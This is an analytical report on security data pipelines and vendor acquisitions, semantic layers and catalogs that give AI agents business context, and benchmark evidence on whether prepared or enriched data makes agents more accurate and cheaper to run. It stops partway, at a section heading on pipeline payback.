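The acquirers tried to reassure customers about lock-in. CrowdStrike promised "vendor-neutral integration", and SentinelOne promised "No lock-in" and said customers could send data to its SIEM "or any other destination". Dynatrace also promised that customers could route data anywhere. Palo Alto Networks kept selling Chronosphere's pipeline separately, though it also called the pipeline "key" to its plans for XSIAM.

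The buyers seem to have kept their promises on routing so far. CrowdStrike sells Onum to companies that don't use its SIEM, and its chief technology officer told CRN in *5 Big CrowdStrike Launches For Next-Gen SIEM, AI Security* that teams could filter data out completely or send it "to other locations". Bindplane's new owner, Dynatrace, says the research firm Gartner named Bindplane a leader in its 2026 ranking of observability pipelines. SentinelOne advertises Observo as a way to send less data to SentinelOne's own SIEM and lower the bill, which weakens DataBahn's argument that SIEM vendors have little reason to filter.

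Equal treatment is harder to judge because CrowdStrike's limits on changing the data that enters its SIEM have two plausible explanations. The limits could protect customers from breaking their own detections. They could also keep more data flowing to CrowdStrike, which Kurtz has said he wants. The first explanation will look more likely if CrowdStrike releases Certified Pipelines and lets customers trim a lot of data before it reaches the SIEM.

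Splunk is the clearest example of a vendor favoring the products of its parent, in this case Cisco. Eligible data from Cisco's security and network products gets a "50% weighted ingest rate" in Splunk, which presumably means Splunk counts only half the data's volume. A bank with Cisco firewalls would then pay less to analyze their logs than a bank with similar firewalls from Palo Alto Networks. The people Taylor and Aghaizu interviewed worried mostly about where a pipeline would send data. This discount depends on where the data comes from, but it still makes a competitor's product more expensive to use.

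Query languages can also create a subtler dependence on a vendor. In March 2026, CrowdStrike announced an AI agent that converts Splunk searches into CrowdStrike's query language (CrowdStrike, 2026). The agent would help the bank leave Splunk, but the bank's searches would then be in CrowdStrike's language, and the company announced no tool for converting them back.

Datable's customers have had the most upheaval. Panther bought the company in October 2025, and eight months later Databricks said it would buy Panther, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks acquires cyberattack detection startup Panther* (2026). In *Databricks Completes Acquisition of Panther*, Krioukov, Naglieri and colleagues describe more than 100 Panther connectors that feed data straight into Lakewatch, Databricks' SIEM. They promise that customers will own their data in open formats, which would make leaving easier,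 but they don't mention Datable or promise a pipeline that customers can buy separately.

There is also little evidence that combining the products has made them work better. When CrowdStrike announced the Onum deal, it advertised up to five times the speed of the nearest competitor, up to 50 percent lower storage costs, up to 70 percent faster incident response and 40 percent less ingestion overhead. It gave the same four figures in March 2026, when it announced that it had built Onum into its SIEM. If the integration had produced a large improvement, CrowdStrike would probably have had better numbers to publish. According to notes on its product page, the response figure comes from one customer's case study, and the storage and ingestion figures are projections based partly on data from before a sale.

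CrowdStrike may also not yet have delivered part of what it promised. The company said in 2025 that Onum would begin looking for threats before data entered its platform. But according to its product page, the pipeline detects threats only in data going somewhere other than CrowdStrike's SIEM.

### Valuable, but perhaps not independent

CrowdStrike and SentinelOne together agreed to pay about $515 million for two pipeline companies founded in 2022. They could have built their own pipelines, but Taylor and Aghaizu concluded that buying was proving faster. So DataBahn is probably right that the function is valuable and difficult to do well. The purchases also show how quickly an independent supplier can become part of a platform.

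Splunk's *Ahead of the Curve* goes further and takes the recent wave of acquisitions as proof that "platforms win". But the acquisitions are better evidence of what platform vendors want than of what customers prefer. A vendor may buy a pipeline because its customers asked for one, or because it feared that an independent pipeline would make those customers more likely to leave.

The purchases have removed some of DataBahn's competitors and strengthened others. In November 2025, Taylor and Aghaizu ranked Cribl first and placed five products in the tier below it. Datadog, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne owned or were buying three of the five, which left DataBahn and Abstract Security as the independent companies in that tier. This helps DataBahn with banks that insist on an independent vendor, since they have fewer to choose from, but other banks can get a pipeline from a company they already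 pay.

DataBahn may also lose some of its migration work. CrowdStrike said that customers moving to its SIEM had often needed other companies' tools to transfer their data, and it bought Onum partly to remove that need. Vendors that once needed an independent pipeline to win customers from Splunk can now supply their own.

Insight Partners, DataBahn's lead investor, had also invested in Onum, a pipeline company that was sold to a security platform vendor. A similar sale of DataBahn could be a good result for its investors, but its customers would then depend on a platform vendor again, after paying for a product that was supposed to prevent that.

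## The case for supplying agents from the data platform

DataBahn and the security vendors disagree about who should own the pipeline, but both focus mainly on telemetry. Most employees ask about other things, such as which customers pay late, how many orders shipped in March or when a contract expires. The answers are usually in tables the company already keeps on a data platform such as Databricks or Snowflake. An agent answering these questions needs agreed definitions more than a filter for raw records, because different tables often use the same word for different things.

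### Three answers to one question

Starburst sells software that queries data across several systems. Its *Why Building an Agentic Control Plane is Important* gives the example of revenue, for which finance, sales and product teams can each have a different but correct figure.

A hypothetical contract shows how large the gap can be. On 1 September, a software company starts a one-year subscription for a new customer. The price is $1.32 million less a $120,000 discount, and the company invoices the full amount that day.

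| Team | What its table counts as revenue | This contract, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | The part of the price earned so far, one month out of twelve | $100,000 |
| Sales | The annual value of signed contracts | $1,200,000 |
| Product | The amount invoiced, before discounts and refunds | $1,320,000 |

Suppose the chief executive asks an AI agent for last quarter's revenue. The agent finds all three tables, each with a column named "revenue". An experienced analyst would know to use finance's figure. The agent might choose another and, as Starburst warns, repeat the choice across thousands of questions before anyone notices. A careful model could notice the conflict and ask, so Starburst goes a little too far in saying that this "is not a model problem". But no model can work out from the numbers alone which definition the company prefers.

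A *semantic layer* is a shared set of business definitions that software can apply. The company records once that "revenue" means the sum of the earned amounts in finance's table, and gives the other two measures their own names, such as "bookings" and "gross billings". When the agent requests revenue by quarter, the layer generates the database query, so the agent no longer has to choose a table. Databricks' *What's new with Unity Catalog at Data + AI Summit 2026* (2026) describes Metrics, a feature that lets dashboards and agents use the same definition.

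A *catalog* is an inventory of the company's data that lists what each table contains, who owns it, who may read it and whether somebody has certified it. The catalog helps when the semantic layer has no answer. If the chief executive next asks for revenue by region and nobody has defined the regions, the agent can search the catalog and choose a certified list of regions over an outdated one.

*Lineage* is a record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way. Suppose finance's total looks too high. An analyst can use lineage to trace the total back through the accounting calculation to a feed of refunds that stopped on 12 September. The agent had used the right definition and a certified table, but the total was wrong because refunds were missing.

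These tools can also spread mistakes. Sifflet's *Snowflake Summit 2026 Got One Thing Right and Left One Thing Out* (2026) warns that if lineage is wrong, or if somebody redefines a metric without passing on the change, every agent will get the wrong answer. Sifflet sells software that monitors data for such faults, but the warning is sound, because people are less likely to investigate an error when every agent gives the same figure than when the figures conflict.

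A telemetry pipeline could deliver every invoice perfectly without settling what revenue means. The $100,000 isn't in the invoice because it depends on an accounting rule, the contract's start date and the company's decision to use finance's definition. Normalization solves a similar problem for security records, and works across companies because a failed login means much the same thing at every bank. But revenue can mean three things in one company, so people there have to agree on a definition.

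DataBahn's funding announcement (2026) quoted Forrester as saying that "inconsistent definitions remain major obstacles" to using AI more widely. This is a better argument for a semantic layer, which standardizes definitions, than for a pipeline.

### Databricks and Snowflake

Databricks' claim to be the control plane for agents rests on three connected products. Unity Catalog holds permissions, metrics and lineage. Genie Ontology, launched on 16 June (Databricks, 2026), finds business definitions and supplies them to agents. Unity Gateway controls which models and tools agents may use and how much they may spend. In *AI governance at Data + AI Summit 2026*, Nasi, Leone and colleagues (2026) describe the gateway as "Databricks' control plane for enterprise AI".

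Genie Ontology is the part most relevant to the revenue question. According to Databricks' product documentation, *Genie Ontology*, it combines definitions that employees write with others that the software extracts from queries, dashboards and other existing work. For example, it might learn that revenue questions should go to an agent that the finance team maintains. Each extracted definition gets an authority score based on its source, how often people use it and how recent it is. In *Introducing Genie One, Genie Agents, and Genie Ontology*, Sundell, Wong and Georis compare the method to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. Definitions that employees write or certify generally take priority, and the software may ask the user if it can't resolve a conflict.

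Using popularity to choose between accounting definitions is risky. If people open the sales dashboard most, its definition could outrank finance's until somebody writes finance's down. Databricks sensibly tells customers to define critical measures themselves and let Genie learn the rest, but this means a company still has to settle its most important disagreements over definitions.

Databricks also argues that these controls belong where the governed data already is. The reason, according to Bain & Company, is that each copy of a table needs its own permissions and can fall out of date. People can work with a dashboard that is a few hours old if they know its age, but an agent might act on the old number. If finance corrects September's revenue this morning, an agent that reads last night's copy instead of finance's own table will miss the correction.

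Snowflake makes nearly the same case. On 2 June 2026, Snowflake (2026) announced Horizon Context, which gathers business definitions from databases, data lakes and reporting tools. It gave the example of an agent that recommends a price increase based on revenue figures that each system calculates differently. Snowflake argues that semantic layers outside the platform are hard to keep consistent with the data, so it builds the definitions into its platform. It named the asset manager BlackRock as a user. Google Cloud's *Knowledge Catalog overview* describes a similar product, from which agents can get business rules and lineage through MCP.

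These companies have a large head start in distribution. Databricks says more than 14,000 organizations use Unity Catalog, and Snowflake has more than 13,900 customers. Many of those customers already have tables, permissions and years of queries on the platform, all of which a newcomer would have to connect to. But some of the features were unfinished when the companies announced them. In June, Databricks had not yet released a preview of Glossary, its tool for defining business terms, and Snowflake was still privately testing its visual editor for definitions.

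### Definitions without a single store

A company can agree on what revenue means without keeping all its data in one place. Starburst's design has four layers, from the bottom up:

- A query engine searches data where it already is. Starburst builds it on Trino, an open-source engine that can query many kinds of database.
- A context layer applies shared definitions and policies to the data.
- The agentic control plane decides what agents may do and asks a person for permission when they reach a limit.
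- An interface on top lets the customer change AI models.

Starburst puts definitions below control because rules about actions depend on them. A rule that lets an agent send revenue figures to the board does little good if the agent has wrongly chosen the sales table. Starburst also wants a person to approve every definition before an agent can use it. If a definition changes, it should return to draft until someone approves it again. This is safer for audited figures, but it could be very slow for a company with thousands of measures.

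Euno, an Israeli-American startup that Sarah Levy and Eyal Firstenberg founded in 2023, thinks people can't keep up with that work. According to CTech's *Wiz, Cyera and Eon founders back Israeli AI startup Euno*, its software infers which data to trust from patterns in metadata, such as records of how data moves through a company and who uses it. In the revenue example, it might detect that finance's table feeds the board report while a copy on another server has not changed since March. The software then gives each agent only the context its task requires and enforces access limits.

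Levy disclosed Euno's $23 million Series A to Axios (2026) in September. The investment firm N47 led the round, which brought Euno's total funding to $29 million. The company has about 30 employees, and its customers include AlphaSense, a market research platform, and Zayo, a telecommunications company. Euno has not disclosed its revenue (Dina, *Euno raises $23m to feed AI agents the context they lack*, 2026). Levy says Euno can cut the time needed to prepare context for agents from as much as a year to a few weeks (SiliconANGLE, *Euno raises $23M to build the AI-native context brain for autonomous agents*, 2026). A buyer would also need to know how often Euno picks the wrong table.

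Euno and DataBahn handle different kinds of data, but both expect companies to pay an independent supplier for context, and both compete with platform vendors that offer something similar. Databricks' Genie Ontology also infers definitions from existing work, and Databricks currently doesn't charge for that step. Euno will probably appeal most to companies that spread their data over several platforms and don't want any one platform's vendor to decide which sources are authoritative. Investors have also backed the idea at Jedify, which raised $24 million in June for software that builds a "context graph" on top of a company's existing systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jedify raises $24M to give enterprise AI agents the business context* (2026).

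### One term for several products

"Control plane" means something different in each of these accounts.

| Company | Its name for the product | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| DataBahn | "Agentic data control plane" | Records in motion, and searches of stored telemetry |
| Databricks | "Control plane for enterprise AI" | Agents' use of models and tools, with stored tables and definitions governed through Unity Catalog |
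| Snowflake | "Central control plane for governance" | Stored tables and their definitions |
| Starburst | "Agentic control plane" | Agents' actions, using definitions from the layer below |
| Euno | "Context platform" | Definitions, and which data each agent should trust |

Snowflake (2026) applies the term to Horizon Catalog, the product that contains Horizon Context. Sifflet calls its monitoring software "the control plane for data and AI", and Redpanda, a data-streaming company, sells an "Agentic Data Plane" that controls agents' permissions. Rubinlake's *Agentic Data Control Planes*, an assessment of the category, concludes that the term is "a marketing frame as much as an architecture". A buyer can learn very little from the label, and more from asking whether the product could have chosen finance's revenue table, added the contractor's name to the failed login, or stopped an agent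 from sending an email.

### DataBahn's reply, and how far the products compete

DataBahn responds that much telemetry never reaches the data platforms. It says companies need to give AI systems context "without replicating everything into another platform". The Next Web reports that companies now generate more telemetry than their tools can afford to process, so many have good reason to leave some of it elsewhere. Cribl's *Telemetry is the hardest case of the AI access problem* similarly argues for searching security tools, monitoring products and cheap storage through one layer. Cribl would also normalize records only when somebody queries them. That avoids work on records nobody reads, but it could miss facts that DataBahn adds when records arrive, such as who had a particular laptop that day.

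The reply's point about collection is stronger than its point about copying. Snowflake also says customers can work with live data "wherever it resides", and Starburst's engine leaves data in place. But a query engine can't search the bank's login entries until other software has collected and parsed them. None of this helps with the revenue question, which doesn't involve the login server.

DataBahn therefore hardly competes with Databricks on business questions, and a company could sensibly buy both. DataBahn markets its pipeline as ensuring that "only enriched telemetry reaches Databricks". The bank could use DataBahn to prepare its login records and Databricks to define its revenue.

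Databricks and DataBahn compete in security. When Databricks launched its SIEM, Lakewatch, in March 2026, it promised agents that "parse and enrich telemetry across hundreds of formats", which is much of what Highway does. A bank that stores all its security records in Lakewatch would have less use for DataBahn, except to reduce the volume of records before they reach Lakewatch or to send records elsewhere.

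Investigating the payments clerk's account requires both logins and staff records. Using DataBahn to copy a few staff facts into each login record is probably cheaper than storing every login beside the staff tables in Databricks, since telemetry takes up far more space than staff records. But if DataBahn last copied the staff list a week ago, a login record would not show that the clerk went on leave yesterday. An agent with permission to read the staff table would see the change, so the bank may want to copy only stable facts, such as the clerk's department, and have the agent look up the rest.

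## Whether selected and enriched data makes agents more accurate

The bank would copy a device owner's name into each login record because it expects an agent to do better with that information. DataBahn's case for supplying data to agents depends on the same expectation. Santhana's slogan about AI and data is too loose to test, but it implies narrower claims that researchers have tested: that irrelevant text makes models less accurate, and that normalized and enriched records and shared business definitions make them more accurate. The evidence is strongest for business definitions and surprisingly weak for security records, which are most of what DataBahn handles.

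### Irrelevant text and near misses

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether models get worse just because they have more to read. Chroma works on software that finds relevant passages for AI applications, so it benefits if the answer is yes, but it published its code. Its researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered. They changed only the amount of surrounding text, so that longer inputs did not come with harder questions. The 18 models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less accurate as the text grew. Accuracy fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question.

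Accuracy also depended on the kind of extra text. Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from *distractors*, which are on the right topic but don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best writing advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong one.

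*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that accuracy drops sharply with the first few hard distractors, then levels off as their share rises. When the input contained 100 distracting documents, making 10 of them hard cut the model's attention to the correct document (the weight it gives that part of the input) by 76 percent. Filtering out some of the hard distractors afterwards usually recovered very little accuracy.

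A telemetry pipeline can safely remove irrelevant text more easily than distractors. Highway removes empty fields, standard explanations and exact duplicates, which are mostly irrelevant text. In the clerk's case, the distractors would be the clerk's own mistyped passwords from last week or other people's failed logins that night. These look just like evidence, so a filter written in advance can't safely delete them. Removing irrelevant text should still help a little by shortening the input. But attaching the device's owner to each record could help more, because the agent could immediately identify which failures came from the clerk's own computer.

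### Raw logs and prepared logs

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested normalization directly. They gave five models two records of the same activity. One was the raw output of Linux's logging tool, and the other was a compact version in which each line names the actor, the action and its target, such as a program writing to a file.

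The models had to either judge whether an alert was a real attack or find an intruder who was moving to another machine, securing future access or stealing data. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses attacks or raises false alarms. Each pair lists the compact version's score first.

| Model | Judge an alert | Find movement to another machine | Find secured access | Find stolen data |
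|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.57 |
| *Scenarios (with an attack)* | 8 (3) | 6 (1) | 10 (5) | 9 (4) |

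The compact version scored higher in nine of the twenty comparisons and the raw version in eight. Llama 4 did better with the compact version on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. With so few attacks, missing one can change a score greatly, so these results don't support a general rule in either direction.

However, the comparison excluded raw Windows logs, where preparation probably matters most, because they were too long to give to the models. Converting the logs from one five-minute recording reduced them from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198.

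The conversion added no outside facts, so the experiment did not test enrichment. But the models' mistakes suggest where enrichment could help. Four or more models raised the same 19 false alarms, and in 18 of them the models relied heavily on suspicious names. In one case, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a scheduled task named "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence. If that task was routine maintenance, a note about who ran it and why might have prevented the false alarm. Anand and colleagues thought four of the 19 would be hard for anybody to judge without outside context.

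*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that search for evidence themselves, which is closer to how the bank would use one. The team, mostly from Microsoft, simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and collected its logs in 57 database tables. An agent could take up to 25 steps to answer each of 589 questions. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for finding evidence along the way.

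In one experiment, Wu and colleagues changed which tables GPT-4o could search. The model scored 0.213 with raw logs, 0.260 with raw logs and alerts, and 0.459 with alerts alone. Alerts are selected and partly interpreted data, because a detection rule has picked out an event and listed the accounts and devices involved. The higher score with alerts alone therefore looks like strong support for giving agents less data of better quality.

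But Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alert tables, so removing the raw logs left GPT-4o with a smaller set of records that was certain to contain the answer. A pipeline has to choose records before anyone knows the question, so the experiment shows what perfect selection could achieve rather than what DataBahn can do.

Another part of the experiment is less encouraging for DataBahn. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-4o search all 44 days of records instead of just the period around each attack, its score fell only from 0.260 to 0.248. The questions often gave a date, which made the extra records easier to avoid. Still, an agent with a search tool reads only what its searches return, so a large, untidy data store may reduce its accuracy much less than an untidy context would.

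*CortexCTI* (2026) reports larger gains from organizing threat intelligence (information about known attackers and their methods). Across nine tasks, F1 rose by 22.3 points for agents using GPT-5.4 and by 26.0 points for agents using Claude Haiku 4.5. But the agents also received specialized tools and task instructions, so these figures don't show how much the better-organized data contributed.

Models also make many mistakes when the data is well prepared. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on evidence already linked across three kinds of log. In the paper's example, an application log contains a suspicious request, the host's log shows that the command ran, and network traffic shows that the server sent back what looks like a password file. No single log shows how far the attack got. Even with the logs linked, the best model identified the stage of the attack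 in only 44.44 percent of 216 cases, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four possible answers. The paper did not test the same cases with unlinked logs, so linking may still have helped a lot.

### The 2:18 login, investigated twice

The clerk's account shows how enrichment saves searches. Suppose the bank asks its agent, "Did the clerk make the successful login at 2:18, and what did the account do next?" The table shows how many searches the agent needs if every one works the first time.

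| What the agent needs to know | Raw logs | Enriched records |
|---|---|---|
| Address the login came from | Search the login server's log | Search the SIEM |
| Device that had the address at 2:18 | Search the address-assignment log | Already in the login record |
| Who has that device | Search the device inventory | Already in the login record |
| What the clerk's account is allowed to do | Search the staff directory | Already in the login record |
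| Whether the clerk was at work | Search the leave calendar | Search the leave calendar |
| What the account did next | Search the payments application's log | Search the payments application's log |
| **Total searches** | **6** | **3** |

Both routes lead to the same conclusion, that somebody else was probably using the clerk's account.

An agent working from raw data would usually need more than six searches, because it first has to learn which tables exist and what their columns mean. One question in ExCyTIn-Bench had a two-step reference solution, but GPT-4o worked through a sign-in log and two email logs before it reached the answer. Across models, the share of database queries that worked had a correlation of 0.86 with the final score. Wu and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was understanding the database well enough to write valid queries. Standard field names should make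 that easier, but they did not test this.

Enrichment can also introduce errors that an agent doesn't catch. If the pipeline attached the wrong owner to the laptop, an agent that relied on the record would have no reason to check the inventory, whereas one that did every search itself might find that two sources disagreed.

### Business definitions

Researchers have run better-controlled tests of business definitions. A semantic layer should help because it makes questions less ambiguous, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into database queries.

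*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) compared models' answers with and without written definitions, keeping everything else the same. Each model received a question about a retailer and the structure of all 25 tables in the retailer's database, then wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. In the condition with definitions, the model also received a document of about 2,200 tokens containing formulas for measures such as gross margin, the names of the tables to use by default and warnings about oddities in the data.

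The project's code repository, *semantic-layer-benchmark*, gives results for 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered about 46 to 51 percent correctly without the document and about 68 percent with it. If the document made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tests. Opus did not do significantly better than Sonnet with or without the document, so choosing another leading model would not have made up for the missing definitions.

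These figures probably overstate the benefit for agents. The models had only one attempt, whereas a working agent can normally run a query, look at the result and correct the query. Even with the document, the models got about a third of the answers wrong.

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) tested a stricter arrangement, in which the model chooses a measure and software writes the query. They work for dbt Labs, which sells the semantic layer in the test, but they made the test public. They asked 11 questions about a fictional insurance company, 20 times each, and compared new models' results with GPT-4's from November 2023.

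| Questions and tables | Method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 questions the layer covered, original tables | Model writes SQL | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| The 8 questions the layer covered, original tables | Semantic layer | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All 11 questions, original tables | Model writes SQL | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| All 11 questions, original tables | Semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
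| All 11 questions, three tables added | Model writes SQL | Not reported | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| All 11 questions, three tables added | Semantic layer | Not reported | 98.2% | 100% |

The layer worked very well on the questions it covered but got none of the other three right. When it can't answer, it returns an error, while a model writing its own SQL may return a believable wrong number. For revenue figures that go to a board, an error is much better. Ganz and Perigaud's claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" is too strong, because a model can still choose the wrong measure. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87 percent of the covered questions correctly.

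The three added tables may be the most useful part of the test. They joined information spread over many tables in the original database, and they raised the accuracy of models writing their own SQL by about 20 to 25 points. Adding the semantic layer afterwards raised it by less. But an AI model designed the tables specifically to answer these 11 questions, so a company whose employees ask unpredictable questions should expect a smaller gain.

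axiussdc's *The 7-Table Fallacy* describes a test by Jacob Matson of the database company MotherDuck, in which leading models answered 500 questions with 94 to 95 percent accuracy without any definitions. Matson explained the result by saying, "Good data modeling is the semantic layer." Some people conclude that well-organized tables are enough. axiussdc agrees that good tables are valuable but objects that the test databases are much smaller and cleaner than a large company's. That objection seems right, because clear column names would not help an agent choose among three well-organized tables with different revenue figures.

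### Whether better models make preparation unnecessary

If a model can read a million tokens, write its own queries and clean up messy logs, customers have less need for a separate company to do those things. This is the most serious objection to DataBahn's claim about accuracy, because customers would be paying every year for a service that becomes less useful with each new model.

Some evidence suggests that newer models cope better with long inputs. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on questions about networks of linked items, with inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at every length. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The kind of surrounding text also made little difference. But both models could have lost accuracy before 200,000 tokens, the shortest length tested.

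Developers can also train models to ignore irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new model, describes a test in which adding documents without the answer reduced scores by 30 to 40 percent compared with providing no documents. After the developers trained the model on similar examples, the reduction was 10 percent. If other companies do the same, removing irrelevant text will become less valuable, though it will still save tokens.

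Models are getting better at investigation too. GPT-4o scored 0.293 on ExCyTIn-Bench, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that new models still had not beaten the 56.3 percent reached with the best prompting and retrying techniques. Opus 4.5 passed that mark the next month. The scores for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 date from 25 November 2025, according to the code page for Microsoft's *ExCyTIn-Bench*, so today's models would probably do better.

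Results from more recent tests are mixed. Security Today (2026) reported in April on a test by the security company Simbian in which 11 models looked for attacks in realistic telemetry. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46 percent of the evidence for each type of attacker activity. GreyNoise's *AI Cyber Index* tested 46 models in November 2026. In one task, an agent receives an alert about outgoing traffic and must use recorded data, which includes decoys, to find the attack responsible. GreyNoise reported that the model Beam 1.0 scored 92.5 percent on the 31 problems and GPT-5.4 scored 4.6 percent.

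The 46 and 92.5 percent scores come from different tasks, and GreyNoise considers this one the easiest of its three, so the difference doesn't measure seven months of progress. The gap between Beam 1.0 and GPT-5.4 is more informative because both had the same data. A bank that chose its model poorly could therefore gain far more by changing it than by preparing its records.

Ganz and Perigaud's test is the best evidence on whether the benefit of preparation is shrinking, because it gave old and new models the same questions. On questions the semantic layer covered, its advantage over SQL written by the model was 56 points with GPT-4, 49 with GPT-5.3 Codex and 38 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The advantage shrank in a little over two years but remained large. Letting Sonnet 4.6 reason for longer did not improve its SQL, which makes sense if it lacked information rather than skill.

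In security work, enrichment could help less as agents' searches become more reliable. Suppose that in the two investigations of the clerk's account, each search succeeds with probability *q* and one failure ruins the answer. The agent then succeeds with probability *q*⁶ from raw logs and *q*³ from enriched records. Enrichment raises the success rate from 74 to 86 percent if *q* is 0.95, but only from 94 to 97 percent if *q* is 0.99. Real agents can notice a failed search and try again, which would reduce the advantage further.

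Models can do some of the preparation themselves. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) describes a system in which a language model matches fields in raw logs to OCSF, the open format that Highway often uses, and writes code to convert the values. A bank would save that code and run it on each new record, rather than have an agent work out the same log format in every investigation. The bank would still be using a small pipeline, much like what Cruz builds when it writes a parser. The danger for DataBahn is that pipelines become so easy to build that the bank no longer needs to buy one.

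Better reasoning can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as who had a particular laptop two months ago or which definition of revenue the company prefers. As models reason better, data preparation that preserves or supplies such facts should keep its value longer than preparation that only shortens or tidies existing text.

### A test DataBahn could run

DataBahn's funding announcement reported no test of agents with and without its layer. A useful one would take past investigations with known answers, including false alarms, and give the same agent the same model, instructions and spending limit in each of these conditions:

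- The original records in their original stores, with ordinary search tools.
- The same records in a standard format, with nothing added or removed.
- Those standardized records, plus a device inventory and staff directory that the agent can search.
- DataBahn's complete layer, including Reef.

The second condition would show what normalization contributes. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether DataBahn's enrichment and filtering do better than giving an agent access to the same facts, which a bank could arrange without DataBahn. The bank would want to measure how often the agent reached the right verdict, how much of the evidence it found and how many innocent events it reported as attacks. It would also want to count searches and tokens to judge whether any improvement was worth the cost.

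People who don't know the pipeline's rules should choose the cases. Otherwise the test could repeat the flaw in the alert-only experiment, where the selected data was sure to contain the answer. The test would also need many more cases than Anand and colleagues had. If the complete layer turned 15 percent of cases from wrong to right and 5 percent from right to wrong, about 155 cases would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level.

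DataBahn could also run the same cases with a leading model from a year earlier. A bank considering a multi-year contract needs to know whether the layer's advantage is falling by one point a year or by ten.

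## What data reduction saves and what it can lose

It is still unclear how much DataBahn's layer improves an agent's answers, but a bank can estimate the savings from published prices. A large company that pays for its SIEM by the gigabyte could save hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Nearly all of the savings would come from a lower SIEM bill, with very little from the cost of running AI models.

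### Ways to send less data

Companies usually start by measuring which of their systems produce the most data. A large US healthcare company called its first look at those figures "revelatory", according to *Case Study* by the pipeline vendor Axoflow. Companies can then cut the volume in several ways.

| Method | Example | What the SIEM no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping fields | Remove the standard explanation that Windows attaches to every failed login | Text that is the same in every entry |
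| Removing duplicates | Two collectors send the same entry, and the pipeline keeps one | Nothing, if the entries really are identical |
| Sampling | Keep one in ten records of ordinary visits to the bank's website | Most individual visits, though average loading times stay accurate |
| Summarizing | Replace 6,000 records of connections between two servers with one hourly total | The time and size of each connection |
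| Using cheaper storage | Send routine firewall logs to the data lake instead | The ability to raise alerts on those logs |

Exact duplicates are safe to remove, but they are less common than they seem. The clerk's failed logins look alike, but each has its own timestamp, so merging them is summarizing, which loses information.

Most companies combine these methods. Cribl describes a convenience store company that filters its Windows performance logs by computer and program name, and sends copies of its application logs to its developers. A director at the convenience store company said the lower volume "paid for Cribl out of the box".

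Vendors often give one percentage that combines records moved to a data lake, which a company can still search, with records it has deleted. A 70 percent reduction could therefore mean that all of those records are still searchable or that none are.

### The savings that vendors report

DataBahn said in August 2026 that its platform reduces telemetry by 40 to 70 percent. Taylor and Aghaizu quote Varun Singhal, a security manager at the solar company Sunrun, who credited DataBahn with a 70 percent reduction and about $200,000 in savings. Wheeler's *Unifying Your Data with Federated Search* gives Splunk's figure. Cribl reports the results at Events DC, which runs venues in Washington.

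| Vendor | Customer | Reduction in data | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataBahn | No single customer | 40 to 70% | Not given |
| DataBahn | Sunrun | 70% | About $200,000 |
| Splunk | Autodesk | Not given | 28% of ingestion costs |
| Cribl | Events DC | Up to 60% in some cases | 30 to 35% of its SIEM license |
| Axoflow | Large US healthcare company | 25% | 30% |

Vendors choose which customers to feature, so typical results are probably lower. Headline percentages can also mislead. At Events DC, data volume fell by as much as 60 percent in some cases, but the license requirement fell by about half as much, presumably because other sources had less to remove.

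Autodesk's 28 percent came mainly from moving data to cheaper storage. It kept its most useful logs in Splunk and put archival logs and debug logs, the detailed notes that programmers use to find faults, in Amazon's S3. Singhal didn't say over what period Sunrun saved its $200,000. He thought the "real win" was that the team's work had become easier.

SACR's *Market Guide 2025* goes further than any of these vendors, describing filtering that can cut volume by 80 percent or more "without losing relevant signals". SACR, the research firm that later published Taylor and Aghaizu's report, produced the guide with support from pipeline vendors. The guide suggests filtering out routine successful logins, among other things, which would be a mistake in the clerk's case.

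### When a pipeline pays for itself

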